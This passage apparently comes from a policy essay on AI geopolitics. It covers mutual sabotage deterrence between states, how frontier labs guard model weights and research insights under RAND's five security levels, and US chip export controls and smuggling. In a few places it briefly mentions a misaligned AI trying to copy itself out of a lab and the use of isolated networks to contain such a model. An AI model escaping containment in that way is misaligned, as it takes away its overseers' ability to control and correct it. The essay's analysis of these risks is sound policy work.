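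Detecting more of the real bids barely helps. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but only if the reduction is large. With the worst intelligence in the table, the government never strikes because it doesn't trust its alarms enough. Halving the rate of false alarms makes it confident enough to strike, and it hits 95 harmless projects. A modest improvement in spying could therefore make conflict more likely.

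A second check prevents most mistaken strikes but misses more real bids. The figures in the table apply only if the two checks make unrelated errors. The second check would give much less protection if both agencies misread the same purchase of chips.

If strikes always work, the 20 percent threshold makes sense for a government that considers domination five times as bad as the consequences of striking. If strikes work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 40 percent, and the government in the original case no longer strikes. Doubts about whether sabotage would work make mistaken attacks rarer, but they also weaken the threat of sabotage.

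Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor observation is dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They argue that without agreed limits and inspections, frightened governments would strike earlier and with less evidence. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence about rivals. Arnold's objection still holds, because a government that has planned and threatened a strike could attack by mistake in more ways than one that has renounced such attacks. Inspections might solve the problem, but governments would need them in place before they could safely rely on the threat.

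### Would the threat stop anyone from racing?

Critics of MAIM have also used game theory to argue that it has no stable equilibrium in which each side does best by holding back as long as the other does. A state that launches nuclear missiles at a nuclear power can expect to be destroyed, so it is better off not launching. But a state racing for superintelligence loses some hardware and time if it is sabotaged, and may win everything if the sabotage fails. If the prize is infinitely valuable, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Each side can see this, so each is tempted to attack first.

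Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state threatened with sabotage loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or defies the threat and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well continue the project.

These objections depend on the size of the stakes and the reliability of the sabotage, as another invented example shows. Let holding back be worth 0, dominance 100 and a sabotaged project −10. With a probability *p* of getting past the saboteurs, racing is worthwhile if:

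100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0

This means *p* must be above about 9 percent, so saboteurs would have to succeed at least 91 percent of the time to deter racing. If being stopped also meant a wider conflict, with a loss of 200 for the racing state, they would need to succeed only a third of the time. A government that expects its rival to race regardless is harder to deter, because holding back would then give it a payoff below 0.

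No government treats superintelligence as infinitely valuable, or it would already have spent everything it has on building it. The claim that MAIM can never be stable is therefore too strong. But stopping a project without wider punishment requires very reliable sabotage, which MIRI doubts anyone could achieve. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. A handful of games is weak evidence, but the outcome is plausible.

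A delay can still matter to a country that is close behind. If China trails by about seven months, a six-month delay to American labs would remove most of their lead, unless the Americans delayed Chinese labs in return. The same delay would do almost nothing for Russia, which has no comparable models. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

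They answer Rehman and colleagues by lowering the standard of success. They argue that even if a rival insists on racing, it has to spend money on protection and may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, they say, others learn that its intentions are hostile. The first two benefits are real. The third is doubtful because a country that only wants to protect its industry from hackers and bombs would build the same defences, which is an example of Jervis's security dilemma.

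### Would anyone carry out a large attack?

Rehman and colleagues don't find the threat of a large attack credible. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit them all, because only a few sites can train a frontier model. But the victim could move the work to other data centres, and would have a strong reason to do so after the first strike.

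Past attacks on nuclear programmes give the doubters some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is therefore good evidence that states will attack a weaker country's programme, but poor evidence that they would bomb a nuclear power's. This doubt applies less to covert cyberattacks, which the attacker can deny and which rarely kill anyone.

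Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They may be right morally, but each side will describe its own project as defensive, and even a justified strike can start a war if it hits the wrong data centre.

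Mazarr repeated the RAND objections after reading the reply. He thinks MAIM reverses nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could be fairly calm because its weapons would survive a surprise attack, whereas MAIM requires both sides to leave their most valuable projects exposed to one. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while dispersing and protecting their data centres and staying roughly level with each other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making America's AI industry harder to knock out. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state can avert attacks by protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, or offering rivals something they would lose by attacking, such as shared technology.

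The disagreement over protecting data centres is about whether a lead in AI could be decisive. If it could, protection would shield a state seeking dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason to keep data centres vulnerable. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment that brings total control. If he is right, protection is stabilising because a rival would gain nothing by striking first. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further and cites the MAIM argument as an example of hype about military AI.

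Whichever side of this dispute is right, keeping projects vulnerable to sabotage also makes theft easier. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest grade of security for AI labs, so that rivals can watch and disrupt them. The same openings would let a rival, and perhaps criminals, copy the model weights. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that theft can count as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Such theft might reassure Beijing, but more groups would then have a dangerous model.

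### Less time to detect, decide and bargain

Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves rivals plenty of time to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, worries that it could happen too fast for rivals to react. Neither side can point to experience, because nobody has observed the process.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government needs two months to notice a dangerous project, two more to confirm it and four to negotiate a halt. If the dangerous phase lasts a year, the government has four months to spare. If research goes twice as fast, the phase lasts six months, which leaves only two for a negotiation that needs four. At ten times the speed, the phase ends in about five weeks, before the government notices the project.

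In the six-month case, the government could recover the lost time by skipping confirmation. It would then be acting on alarms that are right 30 percent of the time instead of 77 percent, based on the figures in the false-alarm example. It could also skip the mild early attacks meant to give the other side a chance to back down. A shorter timeline therefore weakens the parts of MAIM meant to prevent a war sooner than it weakens the ability to start one. Faster AI might help analysts sort through intelligence, but it won't shorten the time needed to persuade a suspicious president or get inspectors into a building.

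Very fast progress could also make sabotage pointless. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike. A rival that believes this has to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

Governments could save the most time by agreeing in advance on what each would show the other after an alarm. Washington and Beijing can ask each other questions through their channel for AI incidents, but the answers will be of little use until they can also check them.

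## What would it take to protect a frontier lab from a foreign state?

A frontier lab can protect its models from most criminals with methods that large technology companies already use, but nobody can yet protect an internet-connected model from a leading intelligence service that has made stealing it a top priority. That level of security would probably take years of work and government help. It would also change who can work at a lab and how much outsiders can learn about what happens there.

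### Weights, insights and copied abilities

Model weights are the easiest of a lab's secrets to guard, because the file is so large. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the "AI 2027" scenario, assumes a size of about 2 terabytes. Nobody can memorise such a file or pass it on in conversation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. A lab can keep only a few copies, in guarded buildings, and limit how fast data leaves them. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second but six months at one megabit per second, which gives the lab time to notice the theft.

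A limit like that is hard to keep once the model has customers. Suppose a data centre answers 100,000 people at once and sends each of them 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. That is 20 megabytes a second, enough to carry the whole file out in 28 hours. The lab then has to detect any weights smuggled out among the genuine answers.

Algorithmic insights take up much less data than model weights. Dean considers losing one kilobyte of a lab's most useful text in a month a serious theft. He says this is about a million times less data than the weights, though by his own figures it is two billion times less. Limiting bandwidth cannot stop a theft that small.

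Stolen weights are useful immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithmic insight is useful only to someone with chips and engineers, but can improve every model they train afterwards. At the growth rates Aschenbrenner used, a rival who stole a full year of insights would gain about six months, most of China's current lag.

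A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without a break-in through distillation, which means asking the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, because the answers show only part of what the original can do. The stronger model's owner can check who its customers are, limit how much each account may ask and look for suspicious patterns, but it can't sell access to the model without giving out answers. Only a model that no one outside the lab can use is reasonably safe from this kind of copying.

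### What is known to have been taken

Two well-known leaks of model weights involved no foreign spies, as far as anyone knows. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and in March somebody put the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) counts these as one clear case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

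The most important criminal case concerns a Google engineer, Linwei Ding. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. Police arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding took this know-how using access that Google had given him, at a company with some of the best security in the industry.

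In early 2023 a hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, *The New York Times* reported the following year. OpenAI believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

No court has tested the accusations of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China. Both companies compete with the labs they accuse, and outsiders can't check their account records.

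Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show how much the Chinese labs gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, which is unlikely to explain the quality of its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 at least partly to algorithmic innovations, so a good Chinese model isn't proof of copying.

Some allegations are much broader. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, claimed in 2025 that spies had penetrated all the frontier labs. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. No public evidence establishes either claim.

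The lack of evidence doesn't refute them. Many of the national security experts RAND (2024) interviewed for its report on model weights said that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. China's seven-month lag doesn't settle the matter either. We would expect about that lag from labs with equally good algorithms and fewer chips, but Chinese labs could have got such algorithms from their own research, published papers and people they hired.

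### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues wanted labs and governments to mean the same thing when they called a model secure. They identified 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights and found real-world examples of most of them. The 38 fall into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, physical intrusion, and bribery or blackmail of employees. Another of the nine covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. A lab that defends perfectly against one category can still lose its weights through another.

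The report grades attackers by what a single operation could spend, and defines a security level (SL) for each grade.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of one operation | Examples of the protection it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
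| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, monitoring of insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model is running |
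| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, top-secret standards of protection, tight control over suppliers |

Each level adds to the ones below it, and the biggest change is from SL3 to SL4. Up to SL3, a lab mostly does what well-run companies already do, but thoroughly. At SL4, it must assume the attacker knows of software flaws that nobody else has found, so its most important protections must be built into hardware. Ten leading cyber powers could each run more than a hundred operations at this level a year, so a valuable lab should expect to face several.

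RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half the attackers who reached it, a quarter would get through two layers, 6 percent through four and 0.4 percent through eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off five of the eight, those five count as a single layer, because a foreign service could defeat them all by recruiting that person. The lab then has only four independent layers.

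The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data and about whether a lab must restrict access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer. SL5 is therefore an informed guess about what would work, and it is defined only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by states.

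AI is also changing what each grade of attacker can do. The table rates operations by the human labour they took in 2024. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, who led the work on weights, predicts that models able to compromise a whole business network without a skilled operator could spread within a year. A small gang might then do what used to take ten professionals. The definitions of the levels would still hold, but labs would need stronger measures to reach each one.

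### Protecting what people know

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. Drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, they list 44 kinds of attack and define five insight security levels against the same five grades of attacker. The experts worried most about people. An employee can accidentally give away a valuable idea at a conference or a party, and former employees take what they know to their next job.

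The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information that their own work requires. Dean's estimates help to explain why it matters so much. He starts from the assumption that 0.5 percent of employees with access to a lab's best secrets are spies or are acting under pressure, roughly the rate he gives for the Manhattan Project. If *n* people know a secret and each is compromised independently, then:

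chance of at least one compromised person = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance that at least one person is a spy is over 99 percent with 1,000 people, 39 percent with 100, and about 10 percent with 20. Better vetting lowers the rate of spies, but letting fewer people know the secret has a similar effect and doesn't require anyone to identify the spy. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough.

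At the lowest two security levels, protecting insights requires little beyond good security habits. The third level adds formal classification and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. At the top two levels, researchers would work in shielded rooms, be vetted to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication. These restrictions would disrupt a lab more than the equivalent measures for protecting model weights, because ideas are part of almost everything researchers do.

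A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It might hold the weights at level 4 and the insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves mainly want the finished model. Level 2 is reasonable for ideas that competitors will soon discover themselves, but it would be a bad choice for a training method that could keep the lab ahead for years.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND described what SL5 should achieve, and the non-profit SL5 Task Force is trying to specify how to build it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out a first draft in March. The draft is designed mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, where the research a model does may be worth more to the lab than what customers pay to use it.

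The draft puts development, training and internal use on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building, runs only approved and tested code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Anyone moving more than that has to carry it on encrypted drives. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting, and two people must approve important operations on the weights.

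A lab could not buy all of this today. The authors find that current AI chips lack some of the protections they want. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor for part of their security, and chipmakers don't design commercial AI chips to withstand physical attack. The rule about carrying drives could also make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which labs increasingly want to do.

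The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to existing government standards. It covers only internal use of a model, so it doesn't explain how a lab could serve millions of customers at SL5. It mentions that a misaligned AI might try to copy itself out of the building, but includes no measures designed specifically to prevent that. It also leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state.

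Standards for lower levels are also in development. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, held a workshop whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST 2026). NIST also released a first draft of its own *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson 2026). Existing standards fit AI badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and that operators will hesitate to shut down a suspicious system because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

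### Where do the labs stand?

No frontier lab has shown publicly that it meets SL4 or SL5. The best outside estimates are from spring 2025, and each is one person's judgement. In April, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL2 for protecting their weights and thought Google might be at SL3. Dean thought protection of insights was much weaker, and that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, put most labs between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

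The labs' published commitments point to similar levels of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), an outside assessment, quotes Anthropic's "ASL-3" standard, which the company put into effect in May 2025. The standard is meant to protect model weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states that use untargeted methods, which is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level thieves later, especially if AI research sped up dramatically. By November 2026 the company had announced that it met its own threshold for accelerated progress, so its security matters more now than when it wrote that commitment.

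Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less. In his 2025 policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's framework for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. A company may do more than it has promised, and it has good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret, but governments and customers then have to trust what the company tells them.

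Nevo thinks market forces will leave labs less secure than the public needs them to be. A lab loses money when a competitor steals its model, but it suffers little of the harm if a foreign state uses the model to attack somebody else. A lab that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind rivals that don't. By July 2026 RAND had given the labs and the US government recommendations for data centres that could resist the most capable states, but who will pay to build them is still an open question.

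### When would the work have to start?

Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", giving five years as an example, not a forecast. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, has a schedule of about four years, aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Dean's scenario has the shortest estimate, about a year to get from SL3 to SL5 for weights, but he assumes that the government makes it a top priority. Subtracting each of these periods from the date AGI arrives gives the latest time to begin.

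| Time needed for SL5 | If AGI arrives at the start of 2028 | If AGI arrives at the start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years (the example from Nevo and colleagues) | Start of 2023 | Start of 2030 |
| About four years (the task force's schedule) | Start of 2024 | Start of 2031 |
| One year from SL3 (Dean's scenario) | Start of 2027 | Start of 2034 |

If AGI arrives in 2028, only a crash programme could still be ready in time, and only at a lab that has already reached SL3. A five-year programme that began when RAND published its report in May 2024 would finish in 2029, and one that began today would finish at the end of 2031.

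If AGI arrives in 2035, labs would need to start protecting their insights sooner than their weights. Aschenbrenner argues that labs must protect their insights years before AGI, because the discoveries that make it possible come first. If those discoveries happen three years earlier, in 2032, a five-year programme to protect them would have to start at the beginning of 2027. A programme to protect weights could wait until 2030, but chip designers and builders need to know the requirements before then. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in chips take years to develop, and that a lab can't influence a chip's design once it is finished.

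The task force therefore wants labs to prepare SL5 so that they can activate it within six months, without necessarily doing so. This postpones most of the disruption, which makes it attractive to people who doubt short timelines. But someone then has to recognise six months ahead that SL5 will be needed. In 2026 METR and Anthropic could not easily agree on whether Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A lab racing its competitors would also have a strong incentive to wait for clearer evidence.

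### Why Aschenbrenner and Gladstone want the government involved

Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could stop ordinary industrial espionage by themselves. He points to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation. Once China makes AGI a priority, he wants much stronger security. Models would be trained and run in isolated data centres guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms, hold security clearances and accept constant monitoring. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

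Gladstone AI likewise calls for strict vetting, isolation and government help. A lab can sue an employee who leaks a secret, but only the state can threaten prison or check a job applicant against intelligence files. Aschenbrenner also cites an unnamed security expert who estimates that China could probably steal the weights even if a private lab did everything it could to stop it, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10 percent. The estimate is one person's opinion, but RAND agrees that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

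The government's own security record is mixed. Thieves have taken 22 million of its security-clearance files, and the NSA and CIA have both lost hacking tools. Government help would give a lab better intelligence about its attackers and more experienced security testers, but it would not make theft impossible.

Nevo's plan relies on the government to develop security measures that labs can't easily provide themselves, and leaves the decision to use them until later. Over two or three years, agencies would develop tamper-resistant hardware, faster vetting and small secure data centres that run finished models. Government hackers would test important AI systems every quarter. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The early steps would be useful even if AGI is decades away, because they would also protect AI systems that the armed forces already use.

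### What would secrecy cost?

The most obvious drawback of strict security is slower research. Aschenbrenner answers that America would do better to move at 90 percent speed and keep its advantage than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. That comparison assumes that security slows research only a little and prevents all theft. Over two years, a 10 percent slowdown would lose about two and a half months of progress. A 30 percent slowdown would lose just over seven, which is as long as the whole American lead over China. Strict security that slows research this much would make sense only if theft was about to erase at least as much of the lead, or if the stolen model would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

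Nobody has measured how much compartmentalisation would slow AI research. Thiergart expects the kind used in American intelligence programmes to slow it prohibitively, because the research depends on people combining each other's ideas. The slowdown may shrink as AI takes over more of the work, since a lab could then give fewer people access. But that would come late, and labs are already developing the insights worth stealing.

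Strict vetting could also drive away foreign-born staff. Thiergart says a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens, and some are irreplaceable in their roles. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and wants a new system open to anyone who can pass it. The task force's five tiers are an attempt at such a system.

Nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, and Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, both passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Excluding people can also help a rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had worked for its armed forces. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. A researcher forced out of an American lab would take years of insights with them. Vetting still makes sense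 for the few people who could copy a model's weights, if it considers debts, foreign pressure and behaviour as well as nationality.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a lab's models are safe. METR could study Anthropic in 2026 because the company gave outsiders access to its staff and internal data. Under SL5, such a team would need vetting and would have to work in secure rooms, and officials might stop it from publishing its findings. Independent researchers who now test models over the internet could not test one that stayed inside the lab. A competitor might repeat another lab's mistake because nobody could tell it what had gone wrong.

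Some of these security measures also make AI safer. A network with no outside connection makes it harder for a misaligned model to escape, and Thiergart treats such models as a new kind of disloyal insider. She doubts that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks containment could give the lab more time. The lab would still need outsiders to judge whether it was using that time well. Governments already let cleared inspectors into secret weapons programmes, and could set up similar inspections for AI before the labs shut outsiders out.

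Closed institutions also concentrate power. In Dean's scenario, the number of people with access to a leading lab's newest secrets falls from about 2,000 to 100 in 2027. If those hundred people controlled the most capable AI in the world, few others would know what it could do or what they were using it for. Requiring two people to approve an operation protects against one disloyal employee, but not against executives or officials who act together. Aschenbrenner wants leakers to face prison, but that threat would also frighten someone who had seen a lab falsify a safety test. A law this strict would need to give such people a safe way to report to Congress or an independent inspector.

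## Can governments control who has AI chips and protect the data centres that hold them?

A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Governments can control chips more easily than files or ideas because chips are physical objects that officials can count, few companies make them, and a frontier lab needs hundreds of thousands of them. Since 2022 the United States has used this control to make computing power scarce for Chinese labs, but smuggling and the use of offshore data centres, apparently on a scale of billions of dollars, have weakened the effort. The data centres that hold the chips also need protection. Drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war with Iran.

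### From lithography machines to rented chips

Chipmaking depends on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Factories can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and ruins more chips.

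A company such as Nvidia designs the processor in an AI chip, and TSMC in Taiwan usually manufactures it. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that delivers data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them out over the internet.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What the US and its allies restrict | Main gap |
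|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for EUV; ASML and Japanese firms for DUV | All EUV sales to China, and sales of the better DUV machines | Older DUV machines, spare parts and repairs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sales of advanced memory to China | Stockpiles and China's own production |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip | Designers who hide the real customer |
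| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD | The best chips; weaker ones need a licence | Smuggling |
| Rented computing power | Data-centre operators | Since November 2026, chips that serve Chinese companies in large amounts | Small or disguised customers |

A leak early in the chip supply chain does more damage than one at the end, because a lithography machine can produce chips for many years, while a smuggled chip adds only one to China's stock. Anthropic names EUV machines, the servicing of DUV machines and the mass production of memory among China's bottlenecks.

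### How the American rules developed

The first controls, in October 2022, barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same processing power but slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023. The Trump administration blocked a weaker replacement, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

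Renting chips remained legal throughout. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS decided that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

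A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by using data centres in other countries. Under its main test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

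A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

TPP of one H200 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is a low limit for a frontier lab. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. Data centres share one limit if their operators network them to work as one, but a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It couldn't easily combine those chips for one training run, but it could use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

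Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It restores the licence requirement for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that Trump's officials had refused to enforce. It also abolishes a special export category for model weights.

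### How many chips get through?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China, because outsiders can see little of the trade. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

Criminal cases give firmer but partial numbers. Anthropic cites a federal case in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If each chip accounted for $40,000 of a server's price, that would be about 62,000 chips, or some 80 times the limit in the new rule. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips.

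Enforcement can be slow, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Investigators suspect the Singapore-based company, which rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In November 2026 the Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open, and Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

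In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on chips in Southeast Asia legally, so customs officers could not have stopped them. The November rule may therefore matter more than better policing of smugglers, if officials can work out who is renting the chips. A Chinese company could rent them through a subsidiary with a foreign address, or through a start-up that appears to belong to somebody else. The rule covers subsidiaries, but an exporter needs a licence only if it knows whom the chips will serve, and disguised ownership makes that harder to find out.

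### Do the controls hold China back?

Dario Amodei defended the controls in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success had convinced many people that they were useless. He accepted that a Chinese lab could obtain tens of thousands of chips. But he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions, and he thought purchases worth tens of billions of dollars would be very hard to hide. The alleged Supermicro scheme, though large, fits his argument because it would supply only a small fraction of a million chips.

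Anthropic's best evidence comes from executives at leading Chinese labs, who say they are short of computing power and blame the controls. An executive at a large cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". These remarks are fairly credible because the executives are strengthening the case for a policy that hurts them.

Critics argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. A Chinese lab that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue and the lab's feedback to improve its next chip. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants China to have access to earlier generations of American chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. Huang has a commercial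 interest in those sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Anthropic answers that China launched its big chip subsidies years before the controls. The cloud executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. Beijing is unlikely to let its labs become as dependent on American chips as Huang hopes. But a ban probably gives Chinese chipmakers more customers than they would win in open competition, and nobody has measured how much faster they improve as a result.

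Scarcity might also push Chinese labs to find more efficient algorithms. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train a good model on relatively few chips. However, labs need computing power to test new ideas, so scarcity also slows the search. And when a Chinese lab publishes an efficient method, American labs can use it on many more chips. The controls would backfire in this way only if the added inventiveness outweighed both effects, and the steady Chinese lag of about seven months gives no sign of that.

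### The answer depends on the date

An example with invented numbers shows why people with different timelines can disagree about the same controls. Suppose the controls leave Chinese labs with a third of the computing power they would otherwise have. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the controls add log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 years, or almost six months, to the labs' lag.

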